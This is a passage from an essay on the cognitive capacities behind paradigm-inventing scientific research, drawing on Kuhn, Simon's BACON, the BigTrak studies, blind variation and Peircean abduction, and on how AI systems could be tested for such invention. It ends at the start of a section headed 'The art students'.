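# The Cognitive Capacities Behind Paradigm-Inventing Research, and How to Test AI for Them

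## Paradigms, and how researchers study scientific discovery

Most scientific research answers questions that a field has already posed, using methods that the field already trusts, but a small part of it changes the questions. Newton's mechanics, Darwin's natural selection and Einstein's relativity gave later scientists new concepts, and much of the work that followed could not have been described without them. A field's shared questions, methods and concepts are usually called a *paradigm*, a term that the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn brought into general use in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Psychologists, historians and philosophers have since tried to work out what mental abilities it takes to invent a paradigm, and whether they differ from those that ordinary research needs.

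The question is now also practical, because AI systems do research. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) distinguishes AI as an instrument from AI as a participant. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, is an instrument. A participant works on an open problem with little guidance, as an OpenAI model did in May 2026 when it disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. Jeannot considers it an open question whether such systems can also replace a framework. Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, is more doubtful, arguing that a system that learns by predicting existing data stays within the concepts people used to record that data. Both works are essays, and neither reports a test. Running one would first require defining what a framework is and what would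 count as inventing it.

### Kuhn's cycle

A paradigm is the set of concepts, standards and model solutions that a scientific community shares and works within. Kuhn called the work done inside a paradigm *normal science* and likened it to solving puzzles, because the scientist expects a solution to exist and knows roughly what one would look like. Although normal science does not aim at surprises, it leads to them, because people who know precisely what should happen are well placed to notice when something else does. A result that the accepted theory rules out is an *anomaly*. Scientists put most anomalies aside or explain them away. When troublesome ones remain unexplained for long enough, people lose confidence in the paradigm and the field enters a *crisis*. If the community then adopts a rival paradigm, the change is called a *revolution*, and normal science resumes under the new paradigm.

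Kuhn's best-known example is the replacement of phlogiston by oxygen. Eighteenth-century chemists held that a burning body gives off a substance, phlogiston. The theory fitted the fact that wood loses weight in a fire, and it explained why metals share so many properties. Two lines of normal research then created problems for the theory. Chemists had believed that air was the only gas until Joseph Black showed in 1756 that "fixed air" (carbon dioxide) was consistently different from it. Black's successors separated so many more gases that nobody could apply the phlogiston theory consistently to all of them.

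The other trouble was that metals gain weight when roasted. A few Islamic chemists had known this centuries before, but it had worried almost nobody, since weight was one property among many. It became a problem once chemists used the balance routinely and, following Newton, took weight to measure the quantity of matter. They then had to explain why a metal got heavier when, according to the theory, it was losing phlogiston. Some suggested that phlogiston had negative weight, others that particles of fire entered the metal as the phlogiston left. Kuhn estimated that by the early 1770s there were almost as many versions of the theory as there were chemists working on gases, and he regarded such proliferation as a typical symptom of crisis.

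In 1772 Antoine Lavoisier deposited a sealed note with the French Academy, recording his belief that burning bodies absorb some part of the atmosphere. Two years later Joseph Priestley, an English clergyman, heated red oxide of mercury and collected the gas that came off. He first took it for nitrous oxide and then, in 1775, for common air with less phlogiston than usual. Lavoisier made the same gas and at first also thought it was air, only purer. A standard test helped to mislead them both. They mixed two volumes of the gas with one volume of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured what remained. About one volume was left, as with ordinary air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found that almost nothing remained. By 1777 Lavoisier had concluded that the gas was a distinct substance, one of the two main constituents of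 the atmosphere, and had used this conclusion to build a new theory of combustion, which Priestley never accepted.

Kuhn concluded that a discovery of this sort takes time, because it means recognising both that something exists and what it is. Priestley had collected the gas but lacked the concept of oxygen. Lavoisier thought oxygen was a "principle of acidity" that became a gas only by uniting with caloric, the supposed matter of heat, so his concept also differed from the modern one. The new theory gave up the old explanation of what metals have in common without replacing it. Philosophers call this kind of loss "Kuhn-loss".

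### Objections, and a working definition

The philosopher Margaret Masterman counted at least twenty-two senses of "paradigm" in Kuhn's book. Kuhn blamed most of them on inconsistent style and, in a 1969 postscript, kept two. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything that a community of specialists shares, including its laws, models and values. In the narrow sense, it is a single achievement that other scientists imitate, such as Lavoisier's use of the balance. The definition above covers both, since model solutions are among the things that a community shares.

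Other critics disputed the history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, Stephen Toulmin argued that scientists revise their basic ideas far more often, and far less dramatically, than Kuhn's contrast between normal and revolutionary periods suggests. Imre Lakatos and Larry Laudan described sciences in which rival programmes compete for long stretches and none dominates. In the postscript, Kuhn conceded that a revolution may involve fewer than twenty-five people and not seem revolutionary to anyone else, and that a crisis usually precedes a revolution but doesn't have to. This makes his account more accurate but also harder to apply. If small revisions in small groups can be revolutions, Kuhn's account needs a way to distinguish revisions that change the paradigm from those that change only the puzzle-solutions, which he never provided in any detail.

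The structure of DNA is harder to classify. Kuhn's revolutions require scientists to give something up, and the double helix overthrew no established theory, so on a strict reading its discovery was not a revolution. But the structure immediately suggested how a cell could copy genetic information, and a great deal of later biology grew from that. Jeannot still lists it as a paradigm shift, next to relativity and plate tectonics.

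Jeannot's usage is more helpful for studying the mental abilities that invention requires. Whether a new idea had to replace an old theory depends on the field's history, and may have little to do with how hard the idea was to think of. A workable definition of *paradigm-inventing research* is therefore research that introduces new concepts, principles or questions that later researchers use to frame their work, whether or not it overthrows an old theory. Oxygen and the double helix both qualify, though some other cases are less clear.

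The difficulty of a proof does not determine whether it is paradigm-inventing. Erdős had posed the question about distances, and mathematicians agreed on what would settle it. The OpenAI model's counterexamples used tools from algebraic number theory that, by Jeannot's account, nobody had thought to apply there. The solution is original, but so far it only answers a question someone else posed. It would become paradigm-inventing if mathematicians took concepts from the proof and started asking new questions with them, as happened with groups, which Évariste Galois introduced while working out which polynomial equations a formula can solve.

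A new instrument usually falls outside the definition too. Kuhn noted that a device such as the electron microscope may come from one specialty and cause a crisis in another. But researchers still have to explain the anomaly that an instrument reveals. For decades, chemists weighed roasted metals and found that they had gained weight, yet went on believing in phlogiston.

An equation may or may not be paradigm-inventing by the working definition, as two of Kuhn's examples from the study of electricity show. The Joule–Lenz law, H = RI², gives the heat that a current produces in a wire. Physicists learned something new from it about heat, resistance and current, but they already knew what all three were, so the law is not paradigm-inventing. Ohm's law, I = V/R, is paradigm-inventing because it could be true only if "current" and "resistance" changed their meanings. Kuhn thought this was why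 physicists fought it so hard.

An equation written within one paradigm can later become part of another. To explain the radiation inside a heated cavity, Max Planck in 1900 divided the range of possible energies into cells of size hν, where ν is the radiation's frequency and h is a constant. He borrowed the cells from Ludwig Boltzmann as a counting device, and any reasonably small size should have worked. Planck was puzzled to find that only hν gave the right result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn later argued that Planck did not believe in real jumps of energy until 1908, after Albert Einstein and Paul Ehrenfest had insisted on them in 1905–06. If Kuhn was right, a reader in 1900 could have understood every line of Planck's derivation and seen it only as normal science.

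### Invention and acceptance

A weakness of the working definition is that it mentions later work, so whether an idea counts depends partly on what other people do with it. Getting a community to adopt a framework is a different achievement from thinking of it. Philosophers often divide inquiry into generating an idea and justifying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* explains that some add a third part between these, pursuing the idea, which means working it out in more detail. Karl Popper thought logic applied only to justification, and left the origin of ideas to psychologists. Some sociologists hold that "discovery" is a label a community awards afterwards, as a mark of success.

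Scientists have often invented ideas that their contemporaries did not accept. Aristarchus put the sun at the centre in the third century BC, about eighteen centuries before Copernicus. In the seventeenth century, Jean Rey, Robert Hooke and John Mayow proposed that burning bodies absorb something from the air, which is close to what Lavoisier wrote in the sealed note. Kuhn argues that these ideas were neglected because the science of the day had no recognised problem that called for them. Even successful frameworks can take a long time to be accepted. Copernicus made few converts for almost a century after his death, and Newton's physics took more than fifty years to win general acceptance on the Continent.

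Evidence does not always quickly settle which of two theories is better. Hendrik Lorentz and Einstein both had theories that explained the failure to detect the ether, the medium thought to carry light. Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that moving bodies shrink in the direction of travel, while Einstein's 1905 theory did without the ether. Djajadikerta points out that the two theories fitted the known data about equally well at first, and that Einstein's won because much more followed from it.

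If a test of the capacity to invent scores ideas by whether they are accepted, it partly measures timing and persuasion, and the result may take fifty years. But a test that ignores what others do with an idea misses some of the inventing. Kuhn observed that new paradigms start out crude and that their first supporters improve them. A test can reasonably examine how an idea is generated and the early part of its pursuit.

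### How researchers study discovery

Kuhn worked from historical records such as published papers, letters and Lavoisier's note. These records are the only direct evidence about real revolutions. But scientists write much of the record after they know the outcome, and historians tend to pick episodes that ended well. Scientists' memories are not much help either. Later in life, Planck came to share the common view of his 1900 work, which treats it as more revolutionary than Kuhn thinks it was. Philosophers have made similar mistakes. Norwood Russell Hanson presented Kepler's discovery that Mars moves in an ellipse as a model case of *abduction*, inference to a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact. Most scholars now think this neat reconstruction does not match what Kepler did.

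Laboratory experiments let researchers observe thinking as it happens. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon gave fourteen people the planets' distances from the sun and the times they take to orbit it, with no labels and no hint of where the numbers came from. Qin and Simon asked the participants to find a law that summarised the data, and tape-recorded them as they worked. Four found Kepler's third law, which states that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its distance, and one more nearly found it. So people who don't know where the data came from can reproduce part of what looks like a feat of genius in the history books. They reproduced only part of it because Qin and Simon had already chosen the two quantities and asked for a law. The method always has this weakness, because the experimenter has to pose the problem.

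Observers can avoid this by studying scientists where they work. Dunbar, in *How scientists think*, calls this approach "in vivo" and used it to follow researchers working on their own current problems. The problems are real, but observers see only a few laboratories and cannot easily tell which findings hold elsewhere. They also cannot ensure that a revolution happens during their visit. Interest in this kind of evidence has faded. Lynch and Coulter note that the important sociological work on discovery dates from the 1970s to the early 1990s, and that sociologists have said little on the subject since.

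The remaining method is to write a computer program that makes the discovery. BACON, which Herbert Simon and colleagues described in 1981, searches tables of measurements for quantities that stay constant or vary together, and it recovers Kepler's third law. The great advantage of a program is that researchers can inspect every step. Its weakness is similar to that of the laboratory experiment but more severe, because the programmers supply the data, choose the variables and decide what form of law to look for. Sometimes they supply more than they realise. In the late 1970s Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician seemed to rediscover prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, but Djajadikerta notes that many of its concepts were already implicit in the way Lenat had written mathematics into the program.

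### Terms for testing AI systems

Unlike with BACON, nobody writes concepts into current AI systems by hand. A *language model* is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Its developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. An *agent* is a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, for instance by running code, reading the output and choosing what to try next. Some developers chain these steps into an "AI scientist", a system that goes from a literature search to a finished paper. Researchers compare systems using a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

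*Contamination* is the presence of a test's answers, or of later knowledge that gives them away, in a model's training data. It is a severe problem for tests based on historical discoveries. A language model asked why roasted metals gain weight will mention oxygen because its training data contains that explanation many times, so its answer is no evidence that it could have thought of oxygen in 1772. Qin and Simon's experiment would fail for the same reason, since removing the labels hides little from a model trained on many textbooks that list the planets' distances and periods.

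*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the capacity its makers say it measures. A test can be free of contamination and still lack it. Suppose someone invented a solar system with a different law, so that remembering Kepler's was useless. The test would still supply two columns of numbers and ask for the formula that connects them, whereas Kepler first had to suspect that the two quantities were related.

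## Is invention a special capacity or ordinary problem solving?

Theorists disagree about what kind of thinking produces a suspicion like Kepler's that two quantities are related. Herbert Simon and Pat Langley regarded it as ordinary problem solving. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Dean Keith Simonton held that scientists make discoveries by generating many guesses and keeping the few that work. Charles Sanders Peirce and, later, Hanson held that inventing a hypothesis is a separate kind of inference. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind has revived this view to argue that language models cannot do what Einstein did.

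### Discovery as search

Simon started with how people solve puzzles. A solver begins in one position and uses a set of permitted moves to try to reach a position that counts as a solution. The positions these moves can reach make up a *problem space*. The space is usually too large to explore completely, so people rely on *heuristics*, rules of thumb that pick out promising moves without guaranteeing success. Simon's next premise was that scientists do the same thing with data and laws. If he was right, discovery needs no mental faculties beyond those people use to solve puzzles, and a program with suitable heuristics should be able to make discoveries.

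Langley and Simon built BACON to show that a program could discover empirical laws. *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery* (Langley and Zytkow, 1988) lists the three heuristics BACON uses to relate two quantities. If the quantities rise together, BACON defines their ratio. If one rises as the other falls, it defines their product. If a quantity stays nearly constant, BACON proposes that it always has that value. BACON treats each new ratio or product as another quantity, so it can apply the same heuristics to it.

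Modern figures show how this leads to Kepler's third law. *Rediscovering Kepler's Third Law* (Wolfram, 2019) gives the planets' distances from the sun (D, with Earth's distance as 1) and their periods (P, here in years). The last three columns contain the quantities BACON's rules define.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.607 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
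| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 1.000 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.234 | 1.000 |

D and P rise together, so the program defines the ratio D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies those two terms and gets D³/P², which is constant. The people in Qin and Simon's experiment used similar heuristics on the same problem.

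Critics usually object that people chose BACON's variables. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, adds that they sometimes chose the numbers too. The first version of BACON worked on three imaginary planets with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27. The equation P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 6/10 fits those three points as exactly as Kepler's law does, and Heeffer suspects that BACON found Kepler's law because its rules were set up to do so. Data from real planets would have distinguished the two equations, since Heeffer's gives Mercury a period of about minus nine days.

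Heeffer's other example is harder to answer. BACON also "rediscovered" the sine law, which gives the angle at which light bends as it passes from one substance into another. But its programmers supplied the sines of the angles, and thinking of the sines was most of the discovery. Early scientists had Ptolemy's table of the angles themselves. For light entering water at 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees, it gives 8, 15.5, 22.5 and 29 degrees. Each step is half a degree smaller than the one before, so somebody had evidently smoothed the numbers. A simple quadratic equation reproduces the entire table, so a program that looked for patterns in the historical data would have found the wrong law.

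The history of Kepler's third law doesn't fit BACON well either. Kepler said he had worked on Tycho Brahe's observations for seventeen years before he found the law in 1618. Heeffer thinks he found it by trying out proportions from geometry and music and comparing them with the observations. All this is strong evidence against BACON as an account of what Kepler did, but much weaker evidence against Simon's general view, because trying out proportions is also a search. Heeffer agrees that discovery is a kind of problem solving and proposes his own search model.

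Defenders of the search view have two replies to the complaint about variables. One is that BACON can define some variables itself. When it studies the temperature of mixtures, its data include names such as "water" and "mercury", which cannot go into an equation. It therefore assigns each substance a number and checks whether the same numbers work in other mixtures. These numbers are what physicists call specific heats. BACON does add a new variable this way, though a person had included the substance in its input as something that might matter.

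Schunn and Klahr (1995), in *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery*, reply more generally that choosing how to represent the data is itself a search through a space of possible representations. This fills a gap in the theory, but calling the choice a search explains little until someone says how the candidate representations arise. The rules of a puzzle determine its problem space, whereas nobody has a list of all the ways to describe a planet's motion.

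### The two-space model and BigTrak

BACON runs through a fixed grid of experiments, while scientists usually choose each experiment based on the last one. David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar therefore proposed that discovery involves searching two spaces at once, one of hypotheses and one of experiments. Scientists use a hypothesis to choose which experiment to run, and a surprising result helps them decide where to look for a better hypothesis.

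Dunbar and Klahr (1988), in *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes*, tested the idea with BigTrak, a toy robot tank with a keypad. They taught twenty undergraduates to program it using every key except RPT. They told the students only that RPT was a repeat key and took a number, N, then gave them up to 45 minutes to find out how it worked while thinking aloud. RPT N repeats the last N instructions once. If the program is "forward 1, fire 1, right 15, RPT 2", the tank moves, fires and turns, then fires and turns again.

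None of the students began with the right idea. Seventeen assumed that N was the number of repetitions, probably because "fire 2" makes the tank fire twice. To find the rule, they had to stop thinking of N as a counter and see that it selected which instructions to repeat. Nineteen of the twenty did, after an average of 19.8 minutes and 18.2 programs. Thirteen of the students, whom Dunbar and Klahr call Experimenters, stopped proposing hypotheses for a while and varied their programs until one revealed the rule. The other seven, the Theorists, saw that the tank sometimes repeated one instruction and sometimes the whole program. That couldn't happen if N were a counter, so they thought of a different kind of rule.

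In a second study, ten other students listed every way they thought the key might work before trying it. Five listed the correct rule, and the other five found it only after running the kind of program that had revealed it to the Experimenters. Dunbar and Klahr also gave the original task to 22 children in the third to sixth grades. Only two found the rule, though fourteen were certain they had. Most kept adjusting the counter idea instead of abandoning it.

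Changing N from a counter to a selector is a small change of framework, and the students made it by ordinary reasoning and experiment, which is good evidence for Simon's view. But if half of the second group could think of the right rule without any evidence, the idea was already easy for people who knew how to program to come up with. Nobody in 1772 could have listed oxygen as a possibility in the same way.

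### Blind variation and simultaneous discovery

Campbell argued in 1960 that someone who goes beyond what is known cannot know in advance which attempt will succeed, and that the attempts are to that extent blind. Discovery therefore needs a supply of varied ideas, a way of selecting among them and a way of keeping the good ones. Blind attempts need not be random, since a scientist may have reasons for every guess, but those reasons are a poor guide to which guess will turn out right. Simonton turned this into a statistical theory, in which the scientists who make the most important contributions are mostly those who make the most contributions of any kind.

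Kepler's work on refraction looks like a clear case of ordinary problem solving. In a 1604 book he drew a diagram of light rays entering water and looked for two lines in it whose ratio stayed the same at every angle. By Heeffer's count he tried eleven possibilities and rejected them all, some by geometry and some by observation. Kepler called this "an almost blind plan of enquiry". He missed the right pair of lines, which was in the diagram.

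The usual objection is that scientists guess too well for this theory to be a complete explanation. Peirce pointed out that there are far too many possible hypotheses for anyone to hit on a true one by chance. Campbell replied that people narrow their guesses using knowledge that they or others gained by earlier trial and error. The reply is reasonable, but it brings the theory very close to Simon's, because knowledge that narrows a search is what Simon calls a heuristic. Kepler, for example, considered only ratios between lines in one diagram. Heeffer's computer model, which paired lines starting from the same point, produced just nine simple candidates.

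Simultaneous discoveries bear on how blind the guessing is. Two or more people often make the same discovery independently. Some historians took this to mean that discoveries are inevitable once conditions are right, but Simonton argued that chance can explain it. Suppose that many scientists each have a small chance of making a certain discovery, and that on average one of them will. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, then gives a 37 per cent chance that nobody makes it, 37 per cent that one person does, 18 per cent that two do and 8 per cent that three or more do. Historical lists of discoveries roughly fit this pattern, with many doubles and few triples, although they can't include the discoveries that nobody made.

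The calculation works only if the scientists are guessing from much the same stock of ideas. If they guessed blindly among all conceivable ideas, two of them would almost never agree. The sine law shows how much the stock matters. Thomas Harriot found it in about 1602, Willebrord Snell in 1621 and René Descartes between 1626 and 1628, although Ptolemy's measurements had been available for about fifteen centuries. A constant small chance of discovery would not produce that cluster. Heeffer credits medieval writers on optics, who had learned to split a ray into components, so that by 1600 people expected to find a fixed ratio between some pair of lines. Snell and Descartes had also both read Kepler's book, so their discoveries were not fully independent. Variation and selection explain quite well how people found the ratio once they were looking for one, but not how they came to look for ratios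 of lines.

### Abduction and Einstein's jump

Peirce thought that neither deduction nor induction could produce a new hypothesis. He illustrated this with a bag of beans. If all the beans in the bag are white and I take a handful, I can deduce that my beans are white. If I take handful after handful and they are always white, I can conclude by induction that all the beans in the bag are white. But if I find some white beans on the table next to a bag of white beans, I may guess that they came from the bag, which is a third kind of inference called abduction. The guess might be wrong, but it is the only one of the three inferences that explains why the beans are there.

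In this example the bag is already in the room. Peirce's general formula says there is reason to suspect that A is true if A would make a surprising fact a matter of course. Philosophers have made the same complaint about this formula, since someone must already have thought of A to reason this way. Hanson answered that scientists can have good reasons to expect a certain kind of hypothesis before they have a particular one. That is plausible, but search theorists can make the same claim.

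The Decoder's news report *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* says that Zahavy makes a similar distinction in his paper *LLMs can't jump* (2026). He accepts that language models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does when diagnosing a disease, but denies that they can invent a new kind of explanation. The paper bases this argument on how Einstein arrived at general relativity.

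Einstein's 1905 theory of relativity covered only observers moving at constant velocity. In 1907, while writing a review article, he began looking for a version that included acceleration. He then had what he called the happiest thought of his life, that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. Conversely, a physicist in a sealed lift accelerating through empty space would see all objects fall to the floor at the same rate, as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that nobody can distinguish gravity from acceleration within a small region. By 1912, he had used this *equivalence principle* to predict that gravity bends light and slows clocks.

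He then needed the mathematics. From the summer of 1912 he worked with a mathematician friend, Marcel Grossmann, on a theory in which gravity is the curvature of space and time. Grossmann found an expression very close to the right one, but the two of them rejected it because they wrongly believed that it did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. They published a clumsier theory in 1913. By the summer of 1915 Einstein knew that it gave the wrong orbit for Mercury and could not handle rotation, so he went back to the approach he had dropped. In November he submitted four papers in four weeks. The third explained Mercury's orbit and the fourth contained the final equations:

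R_ik − ½ g_ik R = −κT_ik

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy that produce it.

Zahavy's argument from this history has five premises:

1. General relativity depends on new axioms, above all the equivalence principle.
2. Einstein did not reach them by induction, because there was almost no data that Newton's theory got wrong.
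3. He did not deduce them, because axioms are what deductions start from.
4. He reached them by abduction, which he performed by imagining physical sensations.
5. Language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but they have no physical experience to draw on.

Zahavy concludes that a language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions but could not have come up with the assumptions.

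The premise about data is mistaken because a theory can have few known errors and still leave evidence unexplained. Physicists had known since Newton that a body's inertial mass, which resists acceleration, equals its gravitational mass, on which gravity acts. This is why all bodies fall at the same rate, and experiments had confirmed it to about one part in a billion. Newton's theory was consistent with this equality but didn't explain it. Einstein said that the falling observer gave this "uncommonly peculiar" law a deep physical meaning.

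Another signal was that Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, which conflicted with the newer theories of fields. Zahavy says this conflict motivated Einstein, and grants that an AI system could plausibly spot it. The oddity in Mercury's orbit helped Einstein reject the 1913 theory and trust the final one. It did not start his search, because astronomers had blamed it on an unseen planet, Vulcan. Zahavy is right that a system trained only to reduce its prediction errors would have had little reason to abandon Newton's theory. But he draws a broader conclusion than this supports, because scientists and AI systems can also look for contradictions and unexplained coincidences.

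His claim about imagined sensations is weaker still. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, report an objection by a critic named Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later reached the same equations without imagining a lift. Feynman started from special relativity, quantum field theory and the assumption that a massless particle of a certain type carries gravity. His derivation shows that the equations do not depend on the thought experiment, but not that anyone could have done without it in 1907, when quantum field theory did not exist. Feynman also knew which equations he was looking for.

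Balani and Panda's counterexample to Zahavy is Planck, who introduced his energy units without imagining any sensation. Their history is doubtful, because they say Planck was responding to a prediction of infinite energy, which physicists didn't fully work out until 1905. In 1900 he was trying to derive a formula that he already knew fitted the measurements. The example still counts against Zahavy, because counting units of energy has nothing to do with bodily feeling. It gives less support to Balani and Panda's theory that a system can abduce only if its errors leave it physically worse off.

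Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body*, argues that Einstein's case can show that imagining physical experience is one way to reach a new principle, but a single case cannot show that it is the only way. Farmer thinks a good diagram or notation can also lead to a new principle by making a hidden relationship easy to see. He describes an AI model that received a figure from a theory of gravitational waves, proposed that its central mathematical structure was equivalent to one used in mapping dark matter, and then checked the match. This is only one suggestive episode, as Farmer acknowledges, but one genuine case would be enough to refute the claim that imagining physical experience is the only way.

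A larger test covers part of the jump. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) gave fourteen models 259 problems in which the stated constraints rule out the answer a model would normally give. Three commercial models gave the usual answer in 106 of 108 trials without the extra constraints, and the correct new answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. So these models can abandon their usual answer when told what is wrong with it. The test doesn't measure whether they can work out what is wrong for themselves, as Einstein had to.

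Zahavy's conclusion therefore doesn't follow as a general limit on language models. He himself restricts it to the physical sciences and allows that a jump in mathematics may draw on something other than physical sensation. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *The Socratic PAUSE*, call the limit debated, because laboratories have confirmed some predictions from hypotheses that the AI system Co-Scientist generated. But a hypothesis can be new and correct without containing a new concept. Zahavy's question about where the first statement of a new principle comes from is still a good one. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) takes up the same question for mathematics and concludes that induction, deduction and abduction each fail to answer it alone.

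### Can models go beyond their training data?

The debate about jumps applies to language models only if they can do more than repeat their training data. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, tested whether they can, and what this ability depends on. They drew on a statistical method for estimating how much remains unseen. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notes, the chance that the next bird is of a new species is roughly 20 per cent. They call a fact that appears exactly once in the training data a *monofact*, and predicted that a model trained on more monofacts would produce more correct statements that were absent from its training data.

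In one experiment, models had to name a material's exact chemical formula from its elements, its desired properties and a description of its crystal structure with the elements' identities removed. The training examples came from the November 2024 version of a database, and the test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 version. For this task, a monofact was a combination of elements that occurred in only one training example. With sixteen attempts per material, one model found 21.3 per cent of the test formulas when none of its training examples contained a monofact and 27.8 per cent when all of them did. Seventy-two per cent of the test materials had combinations of elements that did not appear in the training examples.

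The pattern held when Uzunoglu and colleagues kept the number of different element combinations fixed, so greater variety in the training data does not explain it. It also held in a second task, predicting a change to a DNA sequence. But models trained only on the DNA task did much worse on materials, and the number of monofacts made no difference there, so what they had learned about making discoveries was not general.

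The theory also predicts that a model will produce falsehoods along with its discoveries. If a fraction γ of its plausible new statements are true, it makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every plausible falsehood. That is one discovery per falsehood when γ is a half, and one per nine falsehoods when γ is a tenth. When the test materials came from the same version of the database as the training examples, discoveries and false answers rose together, as predicted. On the later materials, where nearly all the answers were new anyway, a larger share of the answers were correct when there were more monofacts.

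These results are good evidence that models can extend a pattern to cases they were not trained on. Some of the formulas may have appeared in the chemical literature before they entered the database, but that would not explain why the success rate rises with monofacts. The results are little evidence about whether models can invent a framework, because Uzunoglu and colleagues specified the elements, the properties and the form of the answer. Filling in a missing material is normal science, and all three theories of discovery are consistent with a machine doing it.

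### What each position predicts

On Simon's view, an AI system will fail when the answer requires a variable that its representation cannot express, or when its heuristics leave too much to search. These failures should become rarer as people give systems better heuristics, more computing power and ways to change their own representations, and no type of discovery should stay permanently impossible for AI.

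Campbell and Simonton's theory predicts that a system will fail if its ideas are too similar, however many it produces, or if it cannot tell which are good. It also predicts that systems will struggle more in sciences where each test takes months than in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof almost at once. AI systems' recent proofs of open problems fit this prediction, but Simon's theory would also lead us to expect them.

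Zahavy's theory predicts that a language model can work out the consequences of a new physical principle it is given, but can't propose the principle itself, however many attempts it makes. On this theory, a system that can act in a realistic simulated world should do better. Farmer would expect a suitable diagram to help just as much, while Balani and Panda expect any model with fixed weights to fail, whatever its size.

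These predictions could be tested with a model trained only on texts from before 1907. If the model proposed the equivalence principle, Zahavy would be wrong. If it failed, that alone would not show that Zahavy was right, because Simon could blame the model's heuristics and Campbell could say that it had made too few attempts.

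## Finding, framing and choosing a problem

Psychologists use the term *problem finding* for discovering or framing a question that nobody has posed, as distinct from solving one that somebody else has set. Einstein's work on general relativity began this way in 1907, when he asked how to extend relativity to accelerated motion. In Qin and Simon's experiment, by contrast, participants received two columns of numbers and an instruction to find a law.

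Problem finding involves at least two acts. One is finding the question, usually by noticing something odd or unexplained. Another is framing it, which means choosing the terms of a possible answer and deciding what would count as one. A scientist also has to judge whether the question deserves years of work. These acts can be centuries apart. Some chemists knew that roasted metals gain weight centuries before most chemists thought this worth explaining. Lavoisier then framed the question in a way he could answer, by treating air as one of the reacting substances.

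In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan used the term *context of pursuit* for the setting in which scientists judge whether a theory is promising enough to work on. He distinguished this from the *context of acceptance*, in which they judge whether it has enough support to be believed. Laudan argued that it can be rational to pursue a theory one does not believe if it has lately been solving problems faster than its rivals. A new question has no such record, so the scientist has to guess whether it is worth pursuing.

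People who study AI often call skill at such guesses *research taste*, though the term also covers choosing experiments and interpreting their results. Many tests measure only part of it. For instance, *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) fixes the research problem in advance and measures how well a model chooses experiments.

### Turning a vague question into a solvable one

In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Simon called a problem well structured if it has a definite test for a solution and a problem space containing everything the solver will need. His main example of an ill-structured problem was designing a house. The client doesn't specify exactly what would make the house satisfactory, or which materials and layouts to consider. But the architect remembers that a house needs heating, say, and this suggests a smaller problem, which brings further requirements to mind. At any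 moment, the architect is working on a fairly well-structured problem. Simon concluded that solving ill-structured problems takes only search combined with recall, not a special kind of thinking.

Simon's account is convincing for houses, where an architect can remember that heating is needed because earlier architects built heated houses. It works least well where the missing requirement is itself the discovery. A chemist in 1770, for example, could not have remembered that metals combine with part of the air, because nobody had established it.

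Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, base a general criticism of AI research on this gap. Their "easy problem" is one for which a scientist has already specified the input, the output and a measure of success, as the developers of AlphaFold did. Solving it may still take a lot of engineering. The "hard problem" is coming up with the problem, which involves *domain specification* (deciding which phenomena a theory should explain) and *constraint specification* (deciding what requirements the theory must meet). Once a scientist has done both, an easy problem remains.

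Their best example is STAHLp, a program by Rose and Langley that "discovers" oxygen. It starts with two beliefs. The first, from phlogiston theory, is that mercury consists of calx of mercury (its oxide) and phlogiston. The second, from Priestley's experiment, is that the calx consists of mercury and a colourless gas. Combining them gives the absurd result that the calx contains itself, along with phlogiston and the gas. STAHLp looks for the repair that changes its other beliefs least, and adds the gas to its belief about mercury.

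Lavoisier had no such list of ingredients. According to Battleday and Gershman, most chemists on the Continent did not think air could enter into chemical combinations. He had to bring air into the domain of chemistry and impose the constraint that weights before and after a reaction must balance. Rose and Langley had in effect done the first of these for STAHLp when they wrote its inputs. They had also picked two facts from a large and inconsistent record, which included evidence that some metals did not gain weight.

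Scientists usually revise a problem after first specifying it, either because a theory contradicts itself or because it explains more than they expected. Lavoisier, for example, went on to study every operation that absorbs or releases air. Aguilar and Aguirre (2025), in *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?*, highlight another of Battleday and Gershman's points, that these choices are partly subjective and involve taste and style.

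Battleday and Gershman think the hard problem also arises outside revolutions. A first-year graduate student deciding what to study, for example, faces a small version of it. This seems right, and it means that a test of problem finding does not necessarily test for paradigm-inventing research. A system could be good at posing questions within normal science and still never pose one that needs new concepts. In 2024, Battleday and Gershman thought even the graduate student's version was beyond AI.

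### The art students

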